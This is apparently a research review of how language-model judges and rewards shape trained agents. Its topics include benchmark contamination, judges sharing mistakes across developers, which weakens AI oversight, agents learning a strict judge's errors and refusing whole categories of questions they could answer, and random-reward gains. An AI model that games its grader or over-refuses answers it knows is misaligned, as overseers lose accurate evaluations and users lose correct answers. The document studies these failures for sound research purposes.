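The cut-off argument covered only one model and two benchmarks. Bi-DexHands and its experts' rewards have been public for years. Ma and colleagues also published some of Eureka's rewards and committed to releasing the rest. A current model may have learned from both the experts' rewards and Eureka's better ones, so anyone who reuses these benchmarks needs a new argument.

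Researchers still reuse tasks from the Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands benchmarks. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of searching for rewards on 17 of these tasks, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used 17 tasks from the two benchmarks, and compared its system with Eureka and RF-Agent.

How much the model's prior knowledge matters depends on the claim. Gao and colleagues mainly argue that the search in their method, RF-Agent, is better than Eureka's. They gave both methods the same models and the same number of candidates, so knowledge that the methods share can't easily explain the difference. It could still contribute if one method draws out more of it. For example, RF-Agent prompts the model to analyse how an expert would complete the task and then to estimate whether a candidate reward would produce an expert-level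 agent.

Memory is a more serious concern for the claim that a language model writes better rewards than human experts, or could do so for an unfamiliar robot. Gao and colleagues found that Eureka averaged 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the benchmark's plain score and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward. The larger model may be better at programming, or it may remember more about these tasks. The researchers also modified two tasks to test how the methods handle unfamiliar situations. A remembered reward is less useful on a modified task, although the task can still have a lot in common with the original.

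Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, replaced the source code in the prompt with a written description of the environment. They wanted to help people who don't have the code, and the change did little to hide which environment it was. They adapted the descriptions from public documentation and the simulator's code, and the description of the ant environment begins by naming the paper that introduced it.

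Their results show that a public benchmark is not necessarily an easy one. They ran Eureka ten times on each of five well-known tasks with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. On average, its rewards were worse than the simulator's default on all five. The ant, for example, ran at an average speed of 5.55, compared with 7.04 under the default. Whatever the model had learned about the ant, it couldn't reliably write a reward as good as the published default.

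Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found something similar in DoorKey. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for 13 public tasks, nine in MiniGrid and four with simulated robots. On a larger version of DoorKey, agents reached the goal 2.3% of the time without extra rewards, 58.3% with the model's first reward, and 97.6% after up to three revisions. With a reward written by a person, they reached it 100% of the time.

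The model's first attempts at a reward varied widely. One gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In a test that combined five rewards with five random starts, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%). A model that reliably remembered a working reward for DoorKey would have been more consistent.

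Wang and colleagues labelled 49 revised rewards. In 23 of them, the main problem was rewarding the agent too often. In 17, it was a mistake about the environment, such as using the wrong numbers for MiniGrid's actions. These numbers are in the public documentation, and the prompt also described the available actions. The model evidently had gaps in its knowledge of the environment, and these led to errors in the rewards.

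Of these recent papers, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* has the most detailed prompt controls. The full system gives the model a general list of common mistakes and a diagnosis of what went wrong in training. When the researchers gave the model only the success rate and average reward, success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task. Restoring the list without the diagnosis brought success back to 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. So a large part of the improvement came from advice the researchers had written into the prompt.

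These controls measure the value of advice, much like Motif's "zero-knowledge" prompt. The basic prompt included the environment's name, so the controls don't show how well the model would do if it couldn't recognise MiniGrid. Another of the researchers' tests suggests that an experiment to measure this would need many repetitions. When they removed the text descriptions of events from KeyCorridor, average success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% across five runs. They suspect that some descriptions had misled the model. As with Motif's reworded prompt, a change in the score after redaction wouldn't by itself show what the model remembered.

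### Goals for a game that resembles Minecraft

Knowledge of one game could also lead a judge to reward the wrong things in a similar game. Crafter is a good place to look for this because it borrows many of Minecraft's objects but has far fewer possible actions. Du and colleagues tested a system there called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), in which the language model Codex suggested the goals.

The prompt lists the verbs the agent can use, what it can see and what it is carrying, and ends with the question "What do you do?" To make sensible suggestions matter more, the researchers also made the game harder by replacing its all-purpose "do" action with verb-noun combinations. This gave the agent 260 possible actions, including useless ones such as drinking a furnace.

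Du and colleagues sorted Codex's suggestions into four groups, and also measured how often the agent received a reward for each:

| Type of goal | Examples | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree, attack skeleton | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Out of context | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | mine grass, make diamond | 16.4% | 32.4% |
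| Impossible in Crafter | place lava, make path | 5.0% | 0% |

Some of the impossible goals seem to come from knowledge of Minecraft. Minecraft players can place lava from a bucket and turn grass into a path with a shovel, but neither is possible in Crafter. Building a house, another impossible goal, is one of the first things many Minecraft players do.

However, Codex may simply have produced "place lava" by joining a verb and a noun from the prompt, which lists whatever the agent can see, and Crafter's landscape contains lava and paths. Another impossible suggestion, "make wood", is odd in either game, since players get wood from trees. If Codex had relied heavily on Minecraft guides, it should also have suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which is usually among the first tools a player makes, but it always left this out.

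A second version of the prompt provides slightly better evidence. The original called Crafter only "a game", while the new one called it "Minecraft-like" and told Codex to use its knowledge of Minecraft. The share of impossible goals rose from 5.0% to 24.5%, and the share of good ones fell from 64.9% to 34.1%. We would expect this if Codex were applying Minecraft's rules to Crafter. However, the new prompt also had fewer example goals, a longer list of instructions and a minimum number of suggestions, which might have pushed Codex to offer goals it would otherwise have left out. Running the new prompt with and without the two references to Minecraft would show how much those references mattered.

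The good goals have a similar problem, because some came from the prompt. The original prompt's two worked examples contained seven suggested goals, including six of the ten different good goals that earned the agent a reward. The examples can't have been essential, since agents did about as well with the new prompt, which contained only two example goals. But the original 64.9% partly reflects the prompt as well as what Codex knew.

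The impossible goals probably did little direct harm, since an agent can never achieve them and so never received a reward for them. Goals that went against common sense had a much larger effect, because the agent could often achieve them. They made up 16.4% of the original suggestions but 32.4% of the rewards, and 54.8% of the rewards with the new prompt.

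## What does a trained model inherit from what its judge knows or wrongly believes?

A judge that marks answers to factual questions often sees only the question and the proposed answer, so it has to rely on what it already knows or can work out. This makes question answering a good setting for studying what an agent inherits from its judge, because researchers can use one answer key to check the judge's knowledge, its labels and the agent's later answers.

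### Marking answers without a key

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether language models can mark answers to questions they get wrong themselves. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and worked with business and finance experts to write 160 new ones. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

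Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the better one. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself and whether its prompt included a reference answer written by a person.

| Judge | Judge was right, no reference | Judge was wrong, no reference | Judge was right, with reference | Judge was wrong, with reference |
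|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The numbers are Cohen's kappa values, which are 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 89% of the time where its kappa is 0.78, and about 65% of the time where it is 0.30.

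Without a reference, every judge marked less accurately on the questions it had answered wrong itself. Agreement rose sharply once the judges could read a correct answer, so the difficulty of marking those questions can't explain most of the gap, though it may explain some of it. When Krumdick and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as the reference, agreement rose for all five judges when the answer was right and for none when it was wrong.

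A judge that had memorised a benchmark's answers would presumably gain much the same advantage as one given a reference, but nobody would see the answers in its prompt. Memorised answers probably don't explain the results in the table, since most of the questions were new and many required a calculation. Answering a question takes skill as well as memory, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

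A remembered answer key could also do harm if it is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of MT-Bench's 40 reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. In another test, judges given a wrong reference tended to reject correct answers, and a slightly wrong reference could be worse than an unrelated one or none at all. Occasionally a judge detected the error and disregarded the reference. All these references were in the prompt, so we can only guess that a judge would treat a wrong answer from its training data the same way.

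### Training agents to answer or abstain

*No Free Labels* measures the quality of the labels but not what an agent would learn from them. Yue and Vance studied this in November 2026 with 814 training runs. Their agents were two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know".

The agent received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being accepted has an average reward of p, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when p is above 0.5. In training, the agent gave eight answers to each question, and the algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose five of the eight answers are "Rome" and three are "I don't know". If the judge rejects "Rome", the average reward is 0.19 and training pushes the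 agent towards "I don't know". If the judge accepts it, the average is 0.81 and the push is towards "Rome".

Each run used 750 training questions and tested the agent on roughly 750 others. The runs differed mainly in what decided whether an answer was accepted:

- an answer key
- one of five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw no reference answer
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without a reference
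- one of the small judges with the reference answer in its prompt
- the agent's own majority answer from before training
- artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers had placed by hand.

The small judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the agents' answers, many of them wrong, and the agents trained with it learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds. At the strictest, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained agent's answers.

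A judge that accepts only 35% of answers has to reject many correct ones when most answers are correct. On PopQA, one of the three question sets, about 83% of the untrained Llama's answers were right. Such a judge must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or about 58%, of those right answers, and its prior knowledge can affect only which ones it rejects.

### Correct knowledge mostly stayed behind

If a judge knows which answers are right, it might teach the agent which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared the trained agents with a simple rule applied to the untrained ones. For each new question, they sampled 32 answers from the untrained agent. They replaced its usual answer with "I don't know" on the questions where the samples agreed least, matching exactly how often the trained agent abstained.

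On a scale where a right answer earns 100, "I don't know" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0, agents trained with the answer key averaged 0.8 points less than this rule. Agents trained with Sonnet averaged 0.3 points more and those trained with the reference-reading judge 1.0 more, but both differences could be due to chance. Training mostly taught the agents to do in one attempt what they could already do with 32 samples and a vote. That saves a lot of computing but passes on very little of the judge's knowledge.

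Similar averages could hide an agent learning some facts and losing others, so the researchers also tracked individual questions. With the answer key, Sonnet or the reference-reading judge, training turned 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Agents that learned from their own majority answers, with no outside knowledge, showed similar changes: 0.8 from wrong to right and 1.1 from right to wrong. After subtracting these changes, the graders' knowledge accounted for 0.4 to 1.2 answers per hundred, or about one.

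Even this figure may slightly overstate how well the graders did. Of the 750 new questions from PopQA, 324 closely resembled a training question. Without those 324, the benefit of the answer key fell from 0.4 to 0.2 points.

The effect of a judge's mistakes about single answers also mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, judges accepted their own agents' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so the agents had learned the particular errors their judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

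Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only choose among answers the agent already gives, and that the judge isn't there to help with a new question. One of their artificial graders rewarded a fixed but meaningless selection of wrong answers. When the untrained agent had given one of these answers in 2 to 7 of its 32 samples, that answer became the final answer to the training question in 21–26% of cases, compared with 0.5% for wrong answers of the same kind that earned no reward.

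A judge that has memorised a benchmark's answers could pass some of them on to an agent that trains on the same questions, as long as the agent sometimes produces those answers by itself. If the agent trains on different questions, these results suggest that the judge's memory of individual answers would barely raise the agent's benchmark score.

A knowledgeable judge is still useful. Agents trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than agents trained on their own majority answers, and those trained with the reference-reading judge scored 3.1 points higher. But the majority-answer method came within 0.2 points of using the answer key, without any labels. It did clearly worse in one of the six combinations of agent and question set, where the agent was often confidently wrong. Detecting this problem requires a small set of labelled questions. Similar scores therefore can't show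 that a judge's knowledge produced the gain, especially since other researchers have found that some gains also occur with random rewards.

### A doubt about former states became a rule

The judges' uncertainty about a whole category of questions had a much larger effect. The PopQA training set included 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. The untrained Llama answered 12 correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers.

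Yue and Vance then tested the trained agents on 270 former states and 65 present-day countries that were not in the training questions. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day countries. After training with this judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former states whose capitals it had known, including Yugoslavia, but for only 1% of the present-day countries, and it still named the capital of Kazakhstan.

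The agent still knew most of the answers. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and similar replies, it named the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

The judge's beliefs about former states were often correct but slightly less confident than its beliefs about modern countries, and this small difference determined whether it accepted an answer. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, but at the strictest setting it accepted only answers above about 0.98. In a separate check on TriviaQA, another of the question sets, the judge could answer 67–81% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer.

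The agent then made the difference larger. Another judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The agent trained with OLMo refused to give 89% of the former capitals, including many that OLMo would have accepted, but only 5% of the present-day ones, even though OLMo would have rejected many of those it gave.

The effect probably extended beyond former states. In an earlier test, agents trained with the strict Qwen judge also refused to name most of the capitals they knew for little-known present-day places. This suggests the judge was less confident about places that people write about less, and the agents learned roughly where its confident knowledge ended. Yue and Vance didn't examine the judges' training data, so the link to how often people write about a place is a guess.

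### Changing twelve verdicts

The judges' strictness explains part of the 98%. When the researchers replaced the judges with an answer key that also rejected correct answers at random, and compared agents that abstained equally often, Llama still lost about 50% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen lost 19%. So the agents lost former capitals partly because they were less confident about them to begin with.

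The best evidence that the judge's labels were responsible comes from editing them by hand. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions, so that no judge took part in the training itself. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states, out of 750 training questions:

| Correct former-state answers rejected | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
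|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of two runs, which sometimes differed a lot. For example, when none of the twelve were rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%.

A second version of this experiment is more convincing because it used a lenient threshold, at which the Qwen judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the twelve answers were all accepted and 90% when they were all rejected. Its overall rate of "I don't know" was about the same, at 8% and 6%. Llama refused far more capitals in all three runs with the answers rejected than in the three with them accepted.

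Ordinary monitoring would probably miss a loss like this. At the strictest threshold, agents trained with the judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, nearly the same as the 26.6 for agents trained with random rejections, but the judges had concentrated the refusals in certain categories. Yue and Vance recommend using the judge to score the untrained agent's most confident answers before training and counting how many it rejects in each category.

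They found a second affected category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". Agents trained with the strict judges refused 83% of new questions that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples before training. Agents trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

Answer keys can cause similar damage. On NQ-open, the third question set, the key accepted only certain wordings and rejected 37–39% of the right answers. These errors were spread across all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions, also across all kinds. In four of six runs, Qwen ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

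Answer style also carried over to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, agents trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers. An agent seems able to apply a judge's preference to a new question only if the preference depends on something the agent can recognise there, such as the kind of question or the form of its own answer.

A judge's knowledge seems to reduce the problem but may not remove it if the threshold is strict enough. Sonnet caused none of the capital losses in six runs, but Yue and Vance never made it as strict as the small judges. When they applied the strictest threshold to the judge that could read the reference answers, agents trained with it also refused former capitals, although less often than agents trained with judges that had no reference.

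How far this extends beyond short factual questions is unclear. The agents were small, and a training penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Without that penalty, 22–94% of their answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy fell by about half. The "I don't know" option also gave the agents an easy way to avoid a category. The researchers considered a second experiment in which agents would answer or refuse open-ended requests, but they trained no agents on it because the judges' mistakes in that setting didn't concentrate in any category.

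### Why several judges can share a mistake

Combining several judges can reduce errors if the judges don't all make the same mistakes. If five judges each reject a correct answer 20% of the time, a majority will reject it only about 6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when their mistakes are identical.

Yue and Vance combined their five small judges, each from a different developer, by majority vote, and adjusted the vote until it accepted 35% of the answers. The vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states, and the trained agents lost 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known.

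A vote this strict had to reject about as many correct answers as a single strict judge. It rejected the same ones because the judges were uncertain about the same questions. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The vote still separated right answers from wrong ones better than its individual judges did. A looser vote might still help, since it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers didn't train an agent with it.

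Judges from different companies can share mistakes because the companies train on much of the same public text. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which can pass errors on directly. Yue and Vance cite Goel and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, for the finding that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes.

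Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured shared errors among 18 models from six families. Two models will often fail together on a hard question even if they have nothing in common, so the researchers looked for shared failures beyond what the difficulty predicts. For each question, they calculated:

excess = easiness × (F − p₁ × p₂)

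Here F is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise, p₁ and p₂ are each model's estimated chance of failing a question of that difficulty, and easiness is the share of the other models that answer correctly. Suppose 90% of the other models get a question right, and each of the two models has a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the excess is 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89. If at least one succeeds, the excess is 0.9 × (0 − 0.01), or about −0.01. For models that fail independently, the average excess over all questions is close to zero. A second measure tests whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than that option's general appeal would explain.

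Models from the same family, such as Llama, often failed together. The researchers also found links across families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the models then judged answers from the others on new questions. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match in order, was about 0.5 for both measures on law and business questions and about 0.45 on a set of maths problems.

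This correlation doesn't show that shared training data caused the errors, and Kuai and colleagues leave the cause open. Their measure of how reliable approval is, the share of approved answers that are correct, is also a problem because it falls when a model is wrong more often. If a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 92% of its approvals will be correct for a model with 80% accuracy, but only 75% for a model with 50% accuracy. Weaker models also have more errors to share, which could account for part of the correlation.

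Correcting for shared errors brought little practical benefit. When the researchers combined the three judges, a simple majority vote was 84.7% accurate. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also giving less weight to judges with shared errors raised it only to 88.2%. With only three judges, there may have been little to gain from correcting for shared errors.

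### What models remember about SWE-bench

In coding, the judge may have seen both the task and its solution. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A coding agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and must write a patch, a set of code changes that fixes the problem. Automatic tests then check the patch. The project's own fix has usually been public for years, so a model may have learned it in training.

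Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models could recall about these problems without seeing any code. A model first received only the problem's ID and a small part of its description. Human experts then revealed more of the description step by step and compared the model's replies with the hidden solution. They counted a detail as recalled only if it had not appeared in the prompt.

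Every model tested showed clear evidence of such recall on more than 65% of the problems, and reproduced specific content from the published patch or the tests on more than 18% of them.

The 18% is the better measure of benchmark knowledge. The experts also counted a reply as recall if it identified the right file or function, or the main idea of the fix. Someone who knows the project well could often guess these from the description, in which case the reply would show environment knowledge. Such a guess is much less likely to reproduce exact lines of a patch.

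To see whether this familiarity helps agents solve the problems, the researchers reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it does. The agents' success rate fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

The changes might have made the work harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied them to problems reported after the models' release. The success rate on those problems held steady, although the agents needed more steps. The agents had therefore probably relied partly on familiar details in the older problems.

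### Could a judge favour the published fix?

If a model can recall a published patch when it solves a problem, it might also recall it when judging another solution. Suppose a program crashes when one of its functions receives an empty list. The published fix makes the function return early, while an agent's patch stops the rest of the program from sending it empty lists. Both pass the tests. A judge that remembers the published fix may give a higher score to a patch that resembles it and mistakenly reject the agent's patch. It may also accept a patch that looks like the published fix but contains a new bug.

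This is a hypothesis, because Chen and colleagues tested models that solve problems, and a model that recalls a patch when solving might not use that memory when judging. *No Free Labels* provides some indirect support. The judges' verdicts in that study depended strongly on the reference answer in the prompt, and a remembered patch could work as a reference too. But the study's questions had one correct answer, whereas a software problem often has many acceptable solutions, so resembling the reference is a worse guide to whether a patch is correct.

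Training could pass such a preference on to an agent. If Yue and Vance's results extend to code, the agent might learn general features of published patches, such as their length or where in a project maintainers usually make changes, but it would not learn many individual fixes that it could reuse on new problems. Learning these features could help, since maintainers often have good reasons for their choices, but it could also lead the agent to avoid correct solutions that look unusual.

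A judge's memory would matter more directly if researchers used the judge to choose the best of several patches for a problem in SWE-bench Verified. A judge that remembered the published fix could raise the benchmark score without any training. The tests would still correctly show whether the chosen patch worked, but the score would be weak evidence that the judge could choose patches equally well for a company's private code.

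An experiment could test whether a judge favors published fixes because it saw them in training. Researchers would give the judge pairs of patches that both pass the tests, one similar to the published fix and one different. They would then compare its choices on old public problems with its choices on problems fixed after its knowledge cut-off. The judge might prefer the patch similar to the published fix in both groups because it is better written. A clearly stronger preference on the old problems would be evidence of memory, provided that the two groups were similar in difficulty and patch quality.

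## How can the judge's memory be told apart from the agent's own?

A small network that learns NetHack from scratch starts with no knowledge of the game, so any benefit it gets from what people have written about NetHack must come through the reward. But a language model that learns to answer maths questions may have seen the questions and their answers in its own pretraining. Its score can then rise because it gets better at producing answers it had memorised, even if the judge had no knowledge of them. Experiments with deliberately useless rewards show how large this gain can be.

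### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a public collection of maths questions. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training it scored 49.4%. They repeated the training with different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Change in score (points) |
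|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The wrong-answer and coin-toss rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo, two other model families, and sometimes made them worse. Qwen's gain therefore depended heavily on something it had learned in its earlier training.

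As in Yue and Vance's experiments, training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. When coin tosses decide the rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping keeps them from cancelling out. Clipping stops the algorithm from raising the probability of a piece of text further once it has risen by 20%. Text with a probability of 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6, but text at 0.85 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.02. Text that was already likely could therefore gain more probability than it loses.

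Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same Qwen model, the limit affected at most 0.2% of the text, and the model often improved more without it. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards. The mechanism is unsettled, but in either account the coin toss gave the agent no information about which answers were correct.

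### Did Qwen remember the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether Qwen had seen MATH-500 before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model reproduced the rest exactly, and how often its continuation included the right answer. For comparison, they did the same with LiveMathBench, a newer set of 100 problems.

| Model | Test | Rest of problem reproduced | Right answer given |
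|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The exact reproductions are strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500, since nobody could guess the wording of half the problems.

The answer scores are weaker evidence. This version of Llama answered only 1.6% of the full problems correctly, so its 2.4% on the shortened ones is almost no evidence about memory. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, keeping about a third of its score. Qwen fell from 72.2% to 53.6%, keeping about three quarters. But the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-Math fell from 83.6% to 31.8%, keeping only a slightly larger share than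 Llama. Instruction training may make the memory harder to detect with this test, and some answers can probably be guessed from 60% of a problem.

### Problems nobody had seen

To find out whether memory explained the gains, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. The resulting test, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, in sums of 1 to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact answers would nearly always be 0. They used a graded reward instead:

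reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, it loses 0.2 for absolute error and 0.002 for relative error, and receives 0.798.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step sums and once with 10-step sums. With accurate rewards, it improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed. Useless rewards produced small gains on the 5-step problems, which the researchers attribute to learning the answer format, but these gains mostly disappeared at 10 steps. Llama also needed accurate rewards to improve,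 though it never passed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's gains on MATH-500 came from contamination and not from strong mathematical ability. Their experiment doesn't establish that ability played no part. Besides being new, RandomCalculation tests different skills from MATH-500, because it uses long sums with awkward decimals instead of competition problems. A model could have unused skill at competition problems but not at long sums.

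A comparison within the same kind of problem would be more convincing, and Shao and colleagues have a small one from also testing Qwen on two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's knowledge cut-off, rewards other than the correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the memory explanation, but each set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

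### Skills the model already had

Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that training draws out useful habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short Python program in its answer and predicts the output, although it can't run the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Its accuracy was 61% on answers with code and 28% on those without. After training with rewards assigned by coin toss, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers.

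The researchers produced much of the gain without training the model. When they forced it to begin by saying it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The model also stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers can't explain. Knowing how to solve problems by writing code is still prior knowledge, but it is general and would help on a new test.

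Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen scored 50.6% with its official chat format and 72.2% without it. Training on coin tosses had brought its score to about 70.8%, so the training may largely have recovered performance that the chat format was suppressing. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least outperform better prompting before anyone claims that it improved reasoning.

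Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory inside the model. They copied parts of the trained Qwen's internal activity into the original model, which recovered many of the newly correct answers, but the same procedure recovered very few in Llama. They could also raise or lower Qwen's score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. However, their examples of leaked questions were those that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any it solved by switching to code. They suggest that the small gains on LiveMathBench came from answer format or existing skill rather than memory.

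Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the gains from random rewards, because those rewards also helped a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's output. In one run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. But they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama and the stronger model. Their better evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may also have seen the test, gained much less. This suggests that contamination alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

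### Random rewards as a test of the agent

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to study what a model is ready to learn. They took copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training and trained each one on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, for three of the copies.

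| Copy of OLMo-2 | Starting score | Accurate rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Near 0% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of main pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Shortly into the next stage | 13.5% | Large gain | +26.8 |

The eight runs behind the last average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others gained far less. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

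Because the problems were new, memorised answers are unlikely to explain these gains. Familiarity with the type of problem might explain them, because OLMo-2's later training included similar word problems. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction alone seems to have brought out behaviour that random rewards could sometimes strengthen.

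Mao and colleagues also prove that rewarding the agent by an independent coin toss gives it no information about correctness, since training would be the same with any other answer key. Choosing the best run afterwards does add some information. With eight runs, the choice adds at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), but that is enough to select a run that did well by luck. A random-reward baseline should therefore be an average over many runs.

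Random rewards can also make a model much worse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were 100 maths questions. With 10,000 general chat prompts, the model barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another. When they trained a version of OLMo 3 on 100 maths questions with random rewards, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86% to about 32%.

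### Four combinations of judge and agent

Researchers can separate the two memories by varying them independently. The judge can be familiar or unfamiliar with the task, and so can the agent, which gives four combinations. The numbers below, invented to show the arithmetic, are average gains in percentage points. The last row gives a random-reward baseline for each agent.

| Source of the reward | Unfamiliar agent | Familiar agent |
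|---|---|---|
| Familiar judge | 14 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar judge | 10 | 24 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 18 |

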